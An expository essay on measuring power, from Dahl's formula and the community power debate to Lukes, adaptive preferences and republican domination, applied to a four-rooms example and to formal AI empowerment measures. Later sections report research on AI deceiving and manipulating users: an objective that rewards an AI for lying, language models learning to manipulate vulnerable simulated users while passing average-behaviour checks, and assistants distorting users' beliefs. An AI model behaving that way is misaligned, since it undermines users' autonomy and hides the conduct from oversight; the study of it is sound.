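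Balzer (1992), in *A Theory of Power in Small Groups*, makes intention part of the formal definition. A exerts power over B when the people involved have the required intentions and believe that A's action causes B's, and B does something B did not originally intend to do. "Otherwise" therefore refers to B's original intention. On a day when B already intended to go to Room 1, A would exert no power over B through the locks in Balzer's sense, whereas M includes that day in its average.

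### What would have happened otherwise

"Not w" doesn't specify what A does instead, so the same action can give A different amounts of power. If the alternative to locking three doors is locking none, A's power over B's being in Room 1 is 0.75. If A would otherwise have locked two of them, B would have ended up in Room 1 three times out of four, and A's power falls to 0.25. If the alternative is A's usual behaviour, which is to lock all three doors on half of the days and none on the rest, B would have ended up in Room 1 with probability 0.625, and A's power is 0.375. Intervention doesn't help here, since we must still say which two actions to compare.

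The baseline probability also limits how high a power score can be. Dahl imagined that two-thirds of the Democratic senators would support an education bill with probability 0.6, and that Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader, could raise this to 0.8, a difference of 0.2. If the probability had started at 0.95, no leader could have scored more than 0.05. Brian Barry's measure avoids this limit. In a passage that *Power and luck* (2012) quotes, he defines your "decisiveness" as the increase in your chance of getting what you want if you try. He then measures your power by the range of unfavourable preferences among other people within which you are still decisive. This uses the same subtraction as Dahl's measure, but repeats it against stronger and stronger opposition.

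Cases with two sufficient causes are harder for any such subtraction. Suppose D has a second set of keys, and A and D each lock all three doors on the same day. If A had not locked them, B would still have been in Room 1 because of D, so A's power is 0, and by the same reasoning so is D's. According to the formula, neither had any power over where B ended up, even though B is locked in.

One remedy is to test A's act in a situation where D's locks are open. Joseph Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause allows such tests, within limits on which facts we may change, and it counts both A and D as causes. Another remedy is to divide the effect between A and D by supposing that they lock up one after the other. Whoever goes first raises the probability from 1/4 to 1, and whoever goes second adds nothing. If both orders are equally likely, each gets credit for 0.375, half of the total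 increase of 0.75. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured the power of voters this way three years before Dahl's paper.

### Five definitions that disagree

In 1964 Riker compared Dahl's definition with four others from the same period. Shapley and Shubik count how often, across every possible order of voters, each voter casts the vote that turns a losing side into a winning one. March's later definition, from 1957, gives more influence to the person whose choice leaves fewer outcomes open. The psychologist Dorwin Cartwright defines A's power over B as the strongest force A could exert on B after subtracting B's resistance. The sociologist Georg Karlsson defines it as the gap between the best and worst situations A can put B in, assuming that B responds as well as possible in each.

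Karlsson's definition is closely related to POWER. When A leaves the doors open, B can have the best of the four rooms, and when A locks them, B gets Room 1. With the rooms' values drawn as before, the difference in value to B averages 0.3, which is how much B's POWER falls when A locks the doors. Measuring A's power over B by A's effect on B's power-to is therefore an old idea in sociology, although Karlsson used B's actual wants rather than averaging over possible ones.

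Riker thought no more general definition could reconcile the five definitions. He imagined three people with equal chances to influence an outcome and no chance to influence each other. Shapley and Shubik's measure gives each person 1/3, March's ranks them as equals, and Dahl's, Cartwright's and Karlsson's give 0 for every pair. Shapley and Shubik's shares always add up to 1, so if one voter loses power, others must gain it, whereas under the three measures that give 0, power can disappear altogether.

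Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of cause. In the first, a cause is a recipe for bringing something about, such as heating iron to make it glow, and the rest of the world is taken as given. In the second, a cause is the complete set of necessary and sufficient conditions that explains an outcome. He thought that Karlsson's definition relied on the first idea and Shapley and Shubik's on the second, with the other three somewhere in between. He considered the recipe idea logically unsatisfactory and criticised Simon for saying that bad weather raises the price of wheat without mentioning that demand must stay the same. His first impulse was to banish the concept of power. Failing that, he wanted each definition to specify its idea of cause.

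Causal models weaken this objection because the modeller has to include demand, or the other voters, along with the variable that someone changes. Some of the disagreement is then about which effect to measure. In the earlier committee of three, where the other two members toss coins, changing a member's vote from no to yes raises the probability that a motion passes from 1/4 to 3/4. By Dahl's measure, that member's power is 0.5 over the motion and 0 over each colleague. Riker got only zeros because he applied Dahl's formula to pairs of members, whereas Dahl, in his study of the senators, had applied it to the decision of the whole Senate.

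But causal models don't make different measures of power agree. In Riker's example, three voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and 51 are needed to win. The Shapley-Shubik index gives them 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, while an index that Riker built from necessary conditions gives 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Both indices give the voter with 49 votes the same power as the voter with 1, since each of them can win only together with the first.

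### Extending the formula to artificial agents

Culp, in an undated post on the online forum LessWrong, summarises an attempt to extend Dahl's formula to more complicated systems. The extension allows A more than two possible actions and adds measures for coalitions and for opponents. Culp calls the work "exploratory" and "partially abandoned", and warns that parts of it may be wrong, including what it says about Dahl. Culp also lists three things the formula cannot do.

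- It cannot represent a chain of means and responses without losing information. Suppose A can only give orders to a porter, who locks the doors with probability 0.9 if told to and never otherwise. A's power over the porter is 0.9, the porter's power over B is 0.75, and multiplying them gives the right answer for A's power over B, 0.675. But if the porter can also lock just one or two doors, a single number for each link no longer tells us enough.
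- It offers no principled way to compare scopes in different areas of life. Dahl had conceded this with his students and the police.
- It doesn't settle which actions to consider or whom to treat as the one in control. The different baselines for A's locks are an instance of this.

AI researchers had by then turned a relative of Dahl's subtraction into something that an agent could learn to maximise. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave artificial agents an extra reward for affecting what other agents did. If A takes action a, the reward for influencing B is

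I(a) = Σ_b P(b | a) log₂ [P(b | a) / P(b)], where P(b) = Σ_a′ π(a′) P(b | a′)

Here b ranges over the things B might do, and π(a′) is the probability that A would have taken action a′. The formula compares B's behaviour after A's actual choice with B's behaviour averaged over everything A might have done. In the four rooms, let b be the room B ends up in, and suppose A locks the doors on half the days. The formula then gives A about 0.68 bits for locking the doors and 0.42 bits for leaving them open. The average, 0.55 bits, is just below A's channel-capacity empowerment of 0.56 bits, because the two formulas differ only in how often A is assumed to lock the doors.

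Dahl's formula treats one of A's actions as the baseline and gives A no credit for it, whereas this reward credits A whenever B's behaviour departs from the average, including when A leaves the doors open and lets B choose freely. It also rewards A for giving B information. In one of the games that Jaques and colleagues used, an agent learned to signal through its movements that there were apples outside another agent's view. The second agent did something it would not otherwise have done, and benefited from it.

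More recent work, such as Oberman's 2026 model of advice and Yang and colleagues' 2025 simulations of an assistant and a bystander, has put more weight on what the affected person can do or stands to lose. The simulations also needed a baseline, and they used an assistant that acted at random. Such an assistant pushes boxes around and sometimes blocks people's way, so a comparison with no assistant could have given a different count of disempowered bystanders.

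## What does counting who wins open decisions leave out?

To use Dahl's formula on a city, a researcher has to choose which responses to look at. The obvious choice is the decisions that people openly fight over. In the community power debate, which ran from the 1950s to the 1980s, political scientists and sociologists argued about whether these decisions show who runs a city.

For his 1953 book on Atlanta, the sociologist Floyd Hunter asked well-informed people who the city's most powerful residents were, instead of counting who won open decisions. He concluded that a small group, mostly businessmen, set the city's main policies. Domhoff's *Basics of Studying Power* describes this "reputational" method. Researchers ask reporters, administrators, fundraisers and similar observers for names, then interview the people named and ask them for more. They stop when no new names come up, usually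 after three or four rounds. The results can depend on whom they ask first and how they word the questions, and newspaper publicity can make someone seem more powerful than they are.

In *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Dahl judged influence by what people did in decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. His "rough test" was how often someone got an important policy started, with or without opposition, or vetoed somebody else's. The most influential people differed from one area to the next, much as few senators had ranked high on both taxes and foreign policy. Dahl took a "pluralist" view of the city, in which no single elite ran everything.

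### Issues that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that both camps used methods that determined their conclusions in advance. They accepted the pluralists' criticisms of Hunter, but thought Dahl had seen only one face of power. People also exercise power when they uphold values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public life, and when they do this most successfully, there is no decision for a researcher to study.

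Bachrach and Baratz took one of their examples from Dahl's book. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, had a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents to advise on redevelopment. The commission never initiated a proposal or vetoed one of Lee's, and Dahl concluded that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz thought it might equally have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose, which would have produced the same record of proposals and vetoes. Dahl himself had noted how good Lee was at guessing what the commission would accept.

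Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called the second face of power "nondecision-making", which means limiting the decisions people make to safe issues. It differs from a council considering a proposal and deciding to do nothing. Their example came from a study of a small town that the researchers called Springdale. The school administrators had serious grievances, but the town had strong rural values, few professionals among its leaders and a tradition of unanimous decisions. The administrators decided to keep their grievances to themselves, so nobody else had to decide anything about them.

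Bachrach and Baratz also thought we need to know why people comply before we can say someone has power over them. They imagined a sentry who orders three men to halt or be shot. The first is a soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries, so the threat makes no difference and the sentry exercises no power. The second tries to break in and the sentry shoots him, which is force rather than power because he didn't comply. The third wants to die and keeps walking so that the sentry will shoot him. He has power over the sentry, because the sentry would face disgrace and prison for failing to fire. Under Dahl's formula, the sentry would have power over the first man if the order made him more likely to stop, whatever his reason.

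Pluralists objected that nobody can observe a non-event. A city fails to decide an endless number of things, and a researcher could pick whichever ones suited a theory. Bachrach and Baratz answered that we can still observe the grievance and whatever suppresses it. They called whatever suppresses it the "mobilization of bias", the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase for values and rules that favour some groups' issues over others'. In Springdale, a researcher could hear the administrators complain in private and see the town insist on unanimous votes.

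This answer works only if somebody has a grievance. Bachrach and Baratz later conceded that if everyone in a community held the same beliefs, nobody could tell whether the consensus was genuine. Dahl had raised the possibility of a false consensus in 1958, but thought researchers would still have to test for it by examining actual decisions.

### Smoke in two steel cities

Another way to study a missing issue is to find a similar place where people did raise it. *The un-politics of air pollution* (Crenson 1971) compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. U.S. Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation for power kept the issue from coming up in Gary for years, although the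 company mostly stayed out of the argument.

In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2021) calls such a case a "double non-event", because the company does nothing and the issue doesn't arise. He argues that we can still look for a causal link, since doing nothing has definite consequences if acting would have led to something else. East Chicago is the baseline, because it shows what similar people did where the supposed power was weaker. Lukes accepts that a full explanation would have to include other institutions and ideas.

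He also assumed that cleaner air would not have cost Gary jobs. Baldwin objects that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker who would rather breathe smoke than risk unemployment might keep quiet even if nobody is suppressing the issue. East Chicago's steelworkers also had jobs to lose, which weakens the objection. But people in a city with one dominant employer may have more to fear from offending it, and that fear could be a source of U.S. Steel's power.

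### Dahl's concept and Dahl's method

Many accounts present the debate as a series of corrections to Dahl's method of counting who wins open decisions. Bachrach and Baratz add control of the agenda, and Lukes adds the shaping of people's wants, which gives the three dimensions of power. Baldwin thinks these accounts are wrong because the debate had little or nothing to do with Dahl's 1957 concept of power. Bachrach and Baratz never cite the 1957 paper, and they criticise only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*. Dahl once counted about 14,000 types of influence.

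Lukes conceded in 2015 that Dahl's 1957 concept of power covers all three dimensions, but he thought it was too broad to have guided the research in New Haven. Baldwin replies that Dahl named the 1957 paper as the conceptual basis for *Who Governs?*, his book on that research. Baldwin also quotes the political scientist Frederick Frey, who wrote in 1971 that the book was full of insights into nonissues, political myths and rules that favour some people.

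Dahl's formula partly supports Baldwin. If w is A removing a proposal from the agenda and x is the proposal failing, then M is positive if the proposal could otherwise have passed. The formula can also cover inaction, because w can be U.S. Steel staying silent and "not w" can be the company calling for cleaner air.

The formula works less well for the mayor's commission. If Lee has already dropped a plan because he expects the commission to oppose it, M is 0, as it was when B went to Room 1 every day and A never touched the keys. The commission would have power under Nagel's definition, but Dahl didn't adopt that idea until 1976. Bachrach and Baratz's objection to the New Haven study therefore also applies to the 1957 formula, though they didn't mention the formula.

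### Agenda control in the four rooms and in Springdale

Suppose A posts a list each morning of the rooms B may enter, instead of locking doors. If A leaves Room 4 off the list, B's option count, channel-capacity empowerment and POWER all fall, but they would fall by the same amount if a flood had closed the room.

If the modeller copies B's options from A's list, the model omits Room 4. It then doesn't show B's loss, because B seems to have had only three options all along. A researcher who studies only the issues that reached a vote makes the same mistake.

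Including every legal option doesn't solve the problem in Gary. The city council could have passed a smoke law at any time, so its option count never fell. The problem also remains in Springdale. Suppose the administrators can either complain or keep quiet, and complaining gets them new schoolbooks if the town's leaders are tolerant but gets them fired if the leaders are vindictive. They can bring about two outcomes in either case, so their option count is 2 and their channel-capacity empowerment is 1 bit.

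POWER doesn't change either if we draw each outcome's value independently from the same range, as we did for the rooms. It is 2/3 under both sets of leaders, because this assumption makes people as likely to want to be fired as to want new books. POWER reflects the threat only if the modeller builds in the fact that people don't want to lose their jobs. If being fired is always worth 0, the administrators' POWER falls to 0.5.

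### A chair without a vote

Someone can also control the result by choosing the order of the votes, even if every proposal gets one. Suppose a committee of three has to choose between a park, a road and a school. A separate chair has no vote but decides which two proposals the members vote on first. The winner then faces the third. The members rank the proposals as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
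|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Park | Road | School |
| 2 | Road | School | Park |
| 3 | School | Park | Road |

Two of the three members prefer the park to the road, two prefer the road to the school, and two prefer the school to the park. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, so every proposal beats one rival and loses to the other. The chair can get any result by choosing the right order:

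| First vote | Final vote is against | Result if members vote for what they prefer | Result if members all plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road or school | Park | Park | School |
| School or park | Road | Road | Park |
| Park or road | School | School | Road |

If members vote for whichever proposal they prefer, the one the chair holds back always wins. Members who plan ahead may vote against a proposal they like in the first round to get a better final result. The chair then needs a different order, but can still get any of the three results.

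The Shapley-Shubik index gives each member 1/3 and the chair 0, because the chair never casts a deciding vote. Counting who wins is misleading in another way, because it doesn't separate influence from luck. If the chair wants the park and the members don't plan ahead, Member 1 wins both votes and seems to be the most influential person on the committee. Like the person who shared the dictator's tastes, Member 1 is only lucky, because Member 2 would have won both votes if the chair had wanted the road.

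The measures used in AI research do capture the chair's power if we make the chair the agent. The chair can bring about three outcomes, which gives an option count of 3, channel-capacity empowerment of 1.58 bits and POWER of 0.75. Dahl's formula also captures it. If the committee would otherwise have drawn the order by lot, a chair who wants the park raises the park's chance from 1/3 to 1, so M is 2/3.

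To get these results, the model has to treat setting the order as an action, include all three proposals and specify how the members vote. It should also allow for other combinations of preferences, because the chair was lucky that the members' preferences formed a circle. If each member is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations form a circle. In the other 204, one proposal beats both rivals and wins whatever the order. Averaged over all 216, the chair's channel-capacity empowerment is only about 0.09 bits.

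The chair has much more power if the rules allow only one vote, between two proposals, and let the chair drop the third. The chair can then keep a proposal off the agenda even when it would beat both of the others, and let the runner-up win. Under these rules, the chair's power averages about 1.03 bits. But the dropped proposal might never appear in the committee's minutes, and a modeller would then have to learn about it some other way, as Crenson did by looking at East Chicago.

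## Do formal measures notice when someone's wants or beliefs are shaped?

The school administrators in Springdale had complaints that they kept to themselves. In 1974 Lukes argued that power can also stop people from having complaints in the first place, and he made this the third dimension of power. A can get B to do something B doesn't want to do, but A can also shape what B wants, so that B complies without any conflict for a researcher to observe.

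People may accept their place because they can't imagine an alternative, think the existing order is natural and unchangeable, or believe that God ordained it. Lukes thought that upbringing, the mass media and control of information could all lead people to think this way. Bachrach and Baratz had assumed that a community without grievances has a genuine consensus, and Lukes objected that this rules out a manipulated consensus by definition. He also cited Dahl's statement in *Who Governs?* that leaders shape people's preferences as well as respond to them.

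### Real interests

In 1974 Lukes held that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. If A has shaped B's wants, we can't find out B's interests just by asking what B wants. Lukes therefore appealed to "real interests", which are what B would want if B could choose with some independence from A's power. He insisted that B, not A, has to make this choice, for example by taking part in democratic politics.

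A claim about the third dimension of power therefore depends on a baseline, as Dahl's formula does. The researcher has to show that B would have thought or acted differently without A's influence, and identify how A prevented this. An open conflict supplies the baseline because we know what the loser wanted. Without an open conflict, the researcher needs indirect evidence.

Lukes later thought his 1974 definition was too narrow and regretted treating each person as having a single set of interests. Steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, for example, had an interest in both breathing clean air and keeping their jobs. But he still thought power can work against people's interests by misleading them and distorting their judgement.

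Heitzig and Potham, who devised goal-attainment power, cite the March 2026 edition of Lukes's *Power* for the idea that the ability to attain goals is a key aspect of power. This edition has a new introduction and reprints the 1974 essay along with later chapters, including two from 2021 on Lukes's more recent views of domination and the third dimension. The idea they cite fits his later view of power as a capacity, but the book is best known for arguing that the powerful can also change people's goals.

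### Quiet in an Appalachian valley

John Gaventa, who studied with Lukes at Oxford, looked for all three dimensions of power in a coal-mining valley on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), he asked why people there rarely protested, although they were poor and a British-owned company held most of the land.

Part of the answer was that the company had far more money and better lawyers than anyone who opposed it, and residents feared losing their jobs or homes if they complained. Gaventa argued that after generations of defeat, people also came to expect to lose and stopped taking part in politics. This left them few chances to work out what they wanted from it and made them more likely to accept the company's view of the valley. The three dimensions therefore reinforced one another.

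Gaventa tested whether people's behaviour changed when the balance of power did. Some residents who found outside allies in the 1970s began to challenge the company. This is good evidence that their earlier silence wasn't contentment, but weaker evidence that the company had shaped their wants, because people who had resented it all along might also have waited until it was safer to speak.

### Who decides what people really want?

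Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's pluralist colleagues, objected that researchers who appeal to real interests can accuse anyone who disagrees with them of "false class consciousness". Raymond Wolfinger, another pluralist, added that if people don't behave as a theory of their interests predicts, we can't tell whether someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong.

Lukes replied that we can look at what people do when the pressure on them eases. He cited the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's observation that the Church lost many followers when the French Revolution cut its contact with them. He also pointed to the Czechs' reaction when the Communist government relaxed its controls in 1968.

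Lower castes in India often adopted the customs of Brahmins, the highest caste, to raise their own position, although the rules forbade it. This suggests that the caste system may not have rested on a genuine consensus, but Lukes admitted that people who try to climb a hierarchy may still accept it. He put more weight on the mass conversions of Untouchables, at the bottom of the system, to religions that preached equality. He conceded that such evidence is never conclusive.

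James Scott, an American political scientist, raised a different doubt, arguing that people who seem to accept domination are usually pretending because open resistance is dangerous. He lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village to research *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Poor villagers there were polite to rich landowners in public, but they mocked them in private, worked slowly and stole small amounts of grain. Scott later found similar behaviour among slaves, serfs and prisoners.

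If Scott is right, the third dimension has little to explain. Lukes accepted that hidden resistance is common but thought it very unlikely to explain all compliance. He endorsed the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people comply. They may be resisting covertly, getting something in return, unaware of their true interests, or without the means to resist, and several of these can be true at once. Scott's method at least lets researchers test for pretence by listening to what people say when the powerful aren't there.

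### Sour grapes

People can also lose interest, without anyone persuading them, in things they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which he named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The adjustment happens without the person noticing, so it differs from deliberately learning to be content with less.

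Elster doubted that rulers could produce such resignation on purpose. They may benefit from it, but that doesn't mean they caused it. Lukes replied with John Stuart Mill's account of how Victorian women came to accept their subjection, and with the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's work on how people absorb a sense of their place. He also thought that someone can exercise power without knowing it, provided they could have found out the effects of their actions. For example, a drug company that never checks whether its product is dangerous still has power over its customers.

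The economist Amartya Sen used a health survey to show why adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who measures well-being by asking people how they feel. Researchers surveyed people near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, even though widows in India were generally deprived. Sen thought the women had learned not to see their poor health as something to complain about.

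The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They didn't think of their situation as unhealthy or unjust until they learned about other ways of living from a government programme. They then began to demand better services. As with Gaventa's miners, outsiders may have underestimated how much resentment these women already felt. But Sen and Nussbaum concluded that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to how well off they are, and that we should look at their real opportunities instead.

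### Persuading B to want one room

Suppose A leaves all four doors open but persuades B to want only Room 1. B used to choose each room equally often but now goes to Room 1 every day. By Dahl's formula, A's power over whether B is in Room 1 is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, the same as when A locked the other three doors.

The measures of B's power don't change. B can still reach four rooms, so channel-capacity empowerment stays at 2 bits. POWER stays at 0.8 because it is an average over goals B might have, without extra weight on B's actual goal. Each room is still the best one in a quarter of the possible cases, and B can still reach it. Goal-attainment power is also calculated over a fixed set of possible goals, so it doesn't change.

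We might try to fix this by using B's current goal. Suppose that before A persuades B, B is equally likely to want any of the rooms each day, and scores 1 for getting the room B wants and 0 otherwise. Afterwards, B wants Room 1 every day.

| Doors | What B wants | Channel-capacity empowerment | POWER | Average score by B's current goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All open | A different room on different days | 2 bits | 0.8 | 1 |
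| All open | Only Room 1 | 2 bits | 0.8 | 1 |
| Three locked | A different room on different days | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Three locked | Only Room 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 1 |

Scoring by B's current goal misses the persuasion, since B gets what B wants in both of the first two rows. It also misses the locks in the last row, because B counts as fully satisfied throughout if A persuades B before locking the doors.

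Averaging over possible goals avoids this second mistake. If B comes to love Room 1 after years behind locked doors, POWER is still only 0.5 and channel-capacity empowerment is still 0 bits. Sen and Nussbaum would approve, because B's scores stay low even though B has come to want less. But if A then unlocks the doors, both measures return to their full values, even if B never thinks of leaving.

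The persuasion does appear if we make A the agent. If A chooses each morning whether to persuade B, and the effect lasts only for that day, A has 0.56 bits of channel-capacity empowerment, the same as with the keys. However, we can't tell from this figure whether A gave B good reasons or wore B down. If we define A's power over B as A's ability to change B's power-to, A has no power over B here.

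If we base effective empowerment on B's habits, it falls to 0 bits when A persuades B. But it would also fall to 0 if B tried all four rooms and found that Room 1 had the best light. To tell these cases apart, we need to know why B's wants changed, and we can't learn that from the record of B's movements.

### Options that B doesn't know about

Suppose A lies to B that Rooms 2, 3 and 4 are locked, without changing what B wants. B believes the lie and never tries the handles. Channel-capacity empowerment and POWER again stay at 2 bits and 0.8, because B could still open any of the doors.

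This mistake is easier to fix. Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER for agents with limited knowledge falls to 0.5 if B knows how to get only to Room 1. Goal-attainment power can also reflect the lie, because it uses a model of how B would behave with each goal. If B would stay in Room 1 even when B wanted to be in Room 3, B can attain only one of the four goals, and B's power falls from 2 bits to 0, ignoring any discount for delay.

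Some changes in what people want come from false beliefs. If A falsely tells B that Room 3 is damp, B may stop wanting to go there, even though B knows that the door is open. B can still achieve the goal "be in Room 3", so a measure that uses only goals of this kind shows no loss of power. If the modeller also includes the goal "be in the most comfortable room", and that room is Room 3, the lie reduces B's measured power because B would go to the wrong room. The result therefore depends on whether the modeller included a goal about comfort.

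An AI system that tries to increase people's power might have a reason to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if the truth would leave those people less able to attain their goals. Suppose two neighbours share a well, and each would take too much water unless they believed the other was watching. If the AI falsely tells each of them that the other is watching, the well lasts longer and their goal-attainment power goes up, so the AI's objective rewards it for the lie.

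To discourage an AI from manipulating what people believe about each other's behaviour, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising it for any gap between those beliefs and its own predictions. They aren't sure that such manipulation is always undesirable, since the AI would do it only when it raises people's total power as the AI's objective measures it. Lukes's third dimension of power gives a reason to disagree, because the people manipulated might object if they knew, and the measure leaves out the AI's control over what they believe.

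They also suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to those goals. This could bring back the problem of scoring by B's current goal. Locking three of the four doors counts as a 2-bit loss for B while the AI considers all four rooms equally likely to be B's goal, but as no loss once the AI is certain that B wants only Room 1, which stays open. An AI that could influence B's wants might make its task easier by narrowing them.

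### Models in which goals can change

Most formal models avoid this problem by assuming that wants stay fixed. Oberman models advice but leaves changing wants to future work. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change over time and the AI's actions can affect it.

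In such a model, we have to decide whether to count B's wants at the start, at the end, or on each day. Suppose an assistant works for B for seven days. B at first wants only Room 3, which is often full, so the assistant can get B in on only half the days. Or the assistant can spend the first day in Room 1 persuading B to want Room 1 instead, and B can then stay there for the rest of the week. Each day in a room B wants scores 1.

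| Which wants count | Total if the assistant leaves B's wants alone | Total if it persuades B |
|---|---|---|
| B's wants at the start | 3.5 | 0 |
| B's wants on each day | 3.5 | 6 |
| B's wants at the end | 3.5 | 7 |

If we count B's wants on each day or at the end, the assistant should persuade B. If we count only B's wants at the start, it shouldn't, but it would also have to keep pursuing those wants even if B changed them for good reasons. An assistant that maximizes only its first-day score has no reason to persuade B, since doing so lowers that score by half a point and raises only later scores. But it also couldn't help B with anything that takes longer than a day.

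Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards. One uses the wants a person would have developed without the AI's influence, which is close to Lukes's baseline. Another uses a privileged set of wants, such as those a person would have in ideal conditions, which raises Polsby's question of who decides what those wants are. They found that every standard either allows influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful.

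In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) later trained language models to please simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

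### Persuasion and distortion in real conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments on how well AI systems change people's minds. Almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

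In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Persuading someone isn't always exercising power over them. Lukes asked whether rational persuasion is a form of power and was inclined to answer both yes, because A causes B to think something B wouldn't otherwise have thought, and no, because B freely accepts A's reasons. The loss of accuracy in the 2025 experiments makes the "no" harder to apply, because people can't properly judge an argument if its facts are wrong. The donations show that AI systems can affect what people do, but a donor may have cared about the cause already.

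In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such influence in ordinary use. They used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, by whether they could distort users' beliefs about reality, distort their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, an assistant could distort a user's beliefs by agreeing that strangers are persecuting the user. It could distort value judgements by saying that a user's partner is abusive after hearing only the user's side. It could lead a user to act against their own values by writing an emotional message that the user sends unchanged.

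About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. These rates are low, but 1 in 1,300 is still hundreds of cases in every million conversations. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and they rose over time.

The figures measure risk rather than harm, because Sharma and colleagues could see only what users typed and had no comparison with what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. Some users may have already held their false beliefs before Claude agreed with them. As with the Appalachian miners, the records don't show how much of people's thinking was their own.

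Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on distorted advice or value judgements, and some of these users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

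## Is a person powerless if someone could interfere but does not?

Suppose A keeps the keys to Rooms 2, 3 and 4 but never locks a door, never threatens to, and never tries to change what B wants. B goes wherever B likes. Republican political theorists hold that B is still not free, though most people would say that B is.

"Republican" refers here to a tradition that began in ancient Rome, not to a political party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the historian Quentin Skinner did much to recover the tradition, and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed it into a modern theory of government. Skinner and Pettit both reject the common view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices.

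The standard republican example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. On the common view, this slave has a good deal of freedom, and he gains more as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans reply that he has no more freedom than before, because the master may still treat him however he pleases. They say the same of a colony whose rulers hardly bother to govern it. Pettit defines a person as free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Domination is exposure to such a power, whether or not anyone uses it. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) adds that freedom rules out being subject to the will of "even a benevolent other".

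### What makes power uncontrolled

Predictable power can still be arbitrary, since a slave who can predict what his master will do is still a slave. But some discretion isn't arbitrary. For example, Congress lets the Federal Reserve use its judgement, but expects it to pursue known goals by permitted means. The political theorist Frank Lovett thinks power stops being arbitrary when effective rules that everyone knows about constrain it, and would still constrain it if circumstances changed. Pettit thinks the people subject to the power must control it themselves, and he now prefers the word "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary". Neither view requires us to decide first whether the power is just.

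Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return them until 24 hours after she asks. If Bob refuses her a drink tonight, he interferes with her choice, but on her terms, so he doesn't dominate her. Simpson (2017) explains in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that this standard is demanding. If Bob keeps to the arrangement only because he thinks it is good for her, he does dominate her, since he could always change his mind. Pettit therefore requires an external check on Bob. Without this requirement, a slave with a kind master would count as free.

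### What B can secure

If we calculate B's power from what A actually does, the keys make no difference. B has 2 bits of channel-capacity empowerment and a POWER of 0.8, just as if A had thrown the keys into a river. To detect them, we have to include everything A could do and ask how well B could do in the worst case. B's guaranteed value is the most B can secure whatever A does:

W = max over B's plans of [ min over A's actions of the value to B ]

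If B wants to be in Room 3 and scores 1 for getting there, W is 0, because A could lock the door. If B wants to be in Room 1, W is 1. With the rooms' values drawn at random as before, B can guarantee only the value of Room 1, which averages 0.5. A could reduce B's channel-capacity empowerment to 0 bits.

The table compares the two approaches. In the third row, A locks all three doors on one day in a hundred, chosen at random, and B doesn't know which day.

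| What A does | Empowerment, from A's behaviour | POWER, from A's behaviour | Empowerment, worst case | Average guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no keys | 2 bits | 0.8 | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| Has keys, never locks | 2 bits | 0.8 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Locks one day in a hundred | 1.94 bits | 0.797 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Locks every day | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.5 |

The worst-case figures fall as soon as A has the keys and never fall any further, so they are the same whether A is kindly or locks B in every day. Most republicans accept that interference matters as well as domination, so they would need both kinds of figure.

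### Does only the probability of interference matter?

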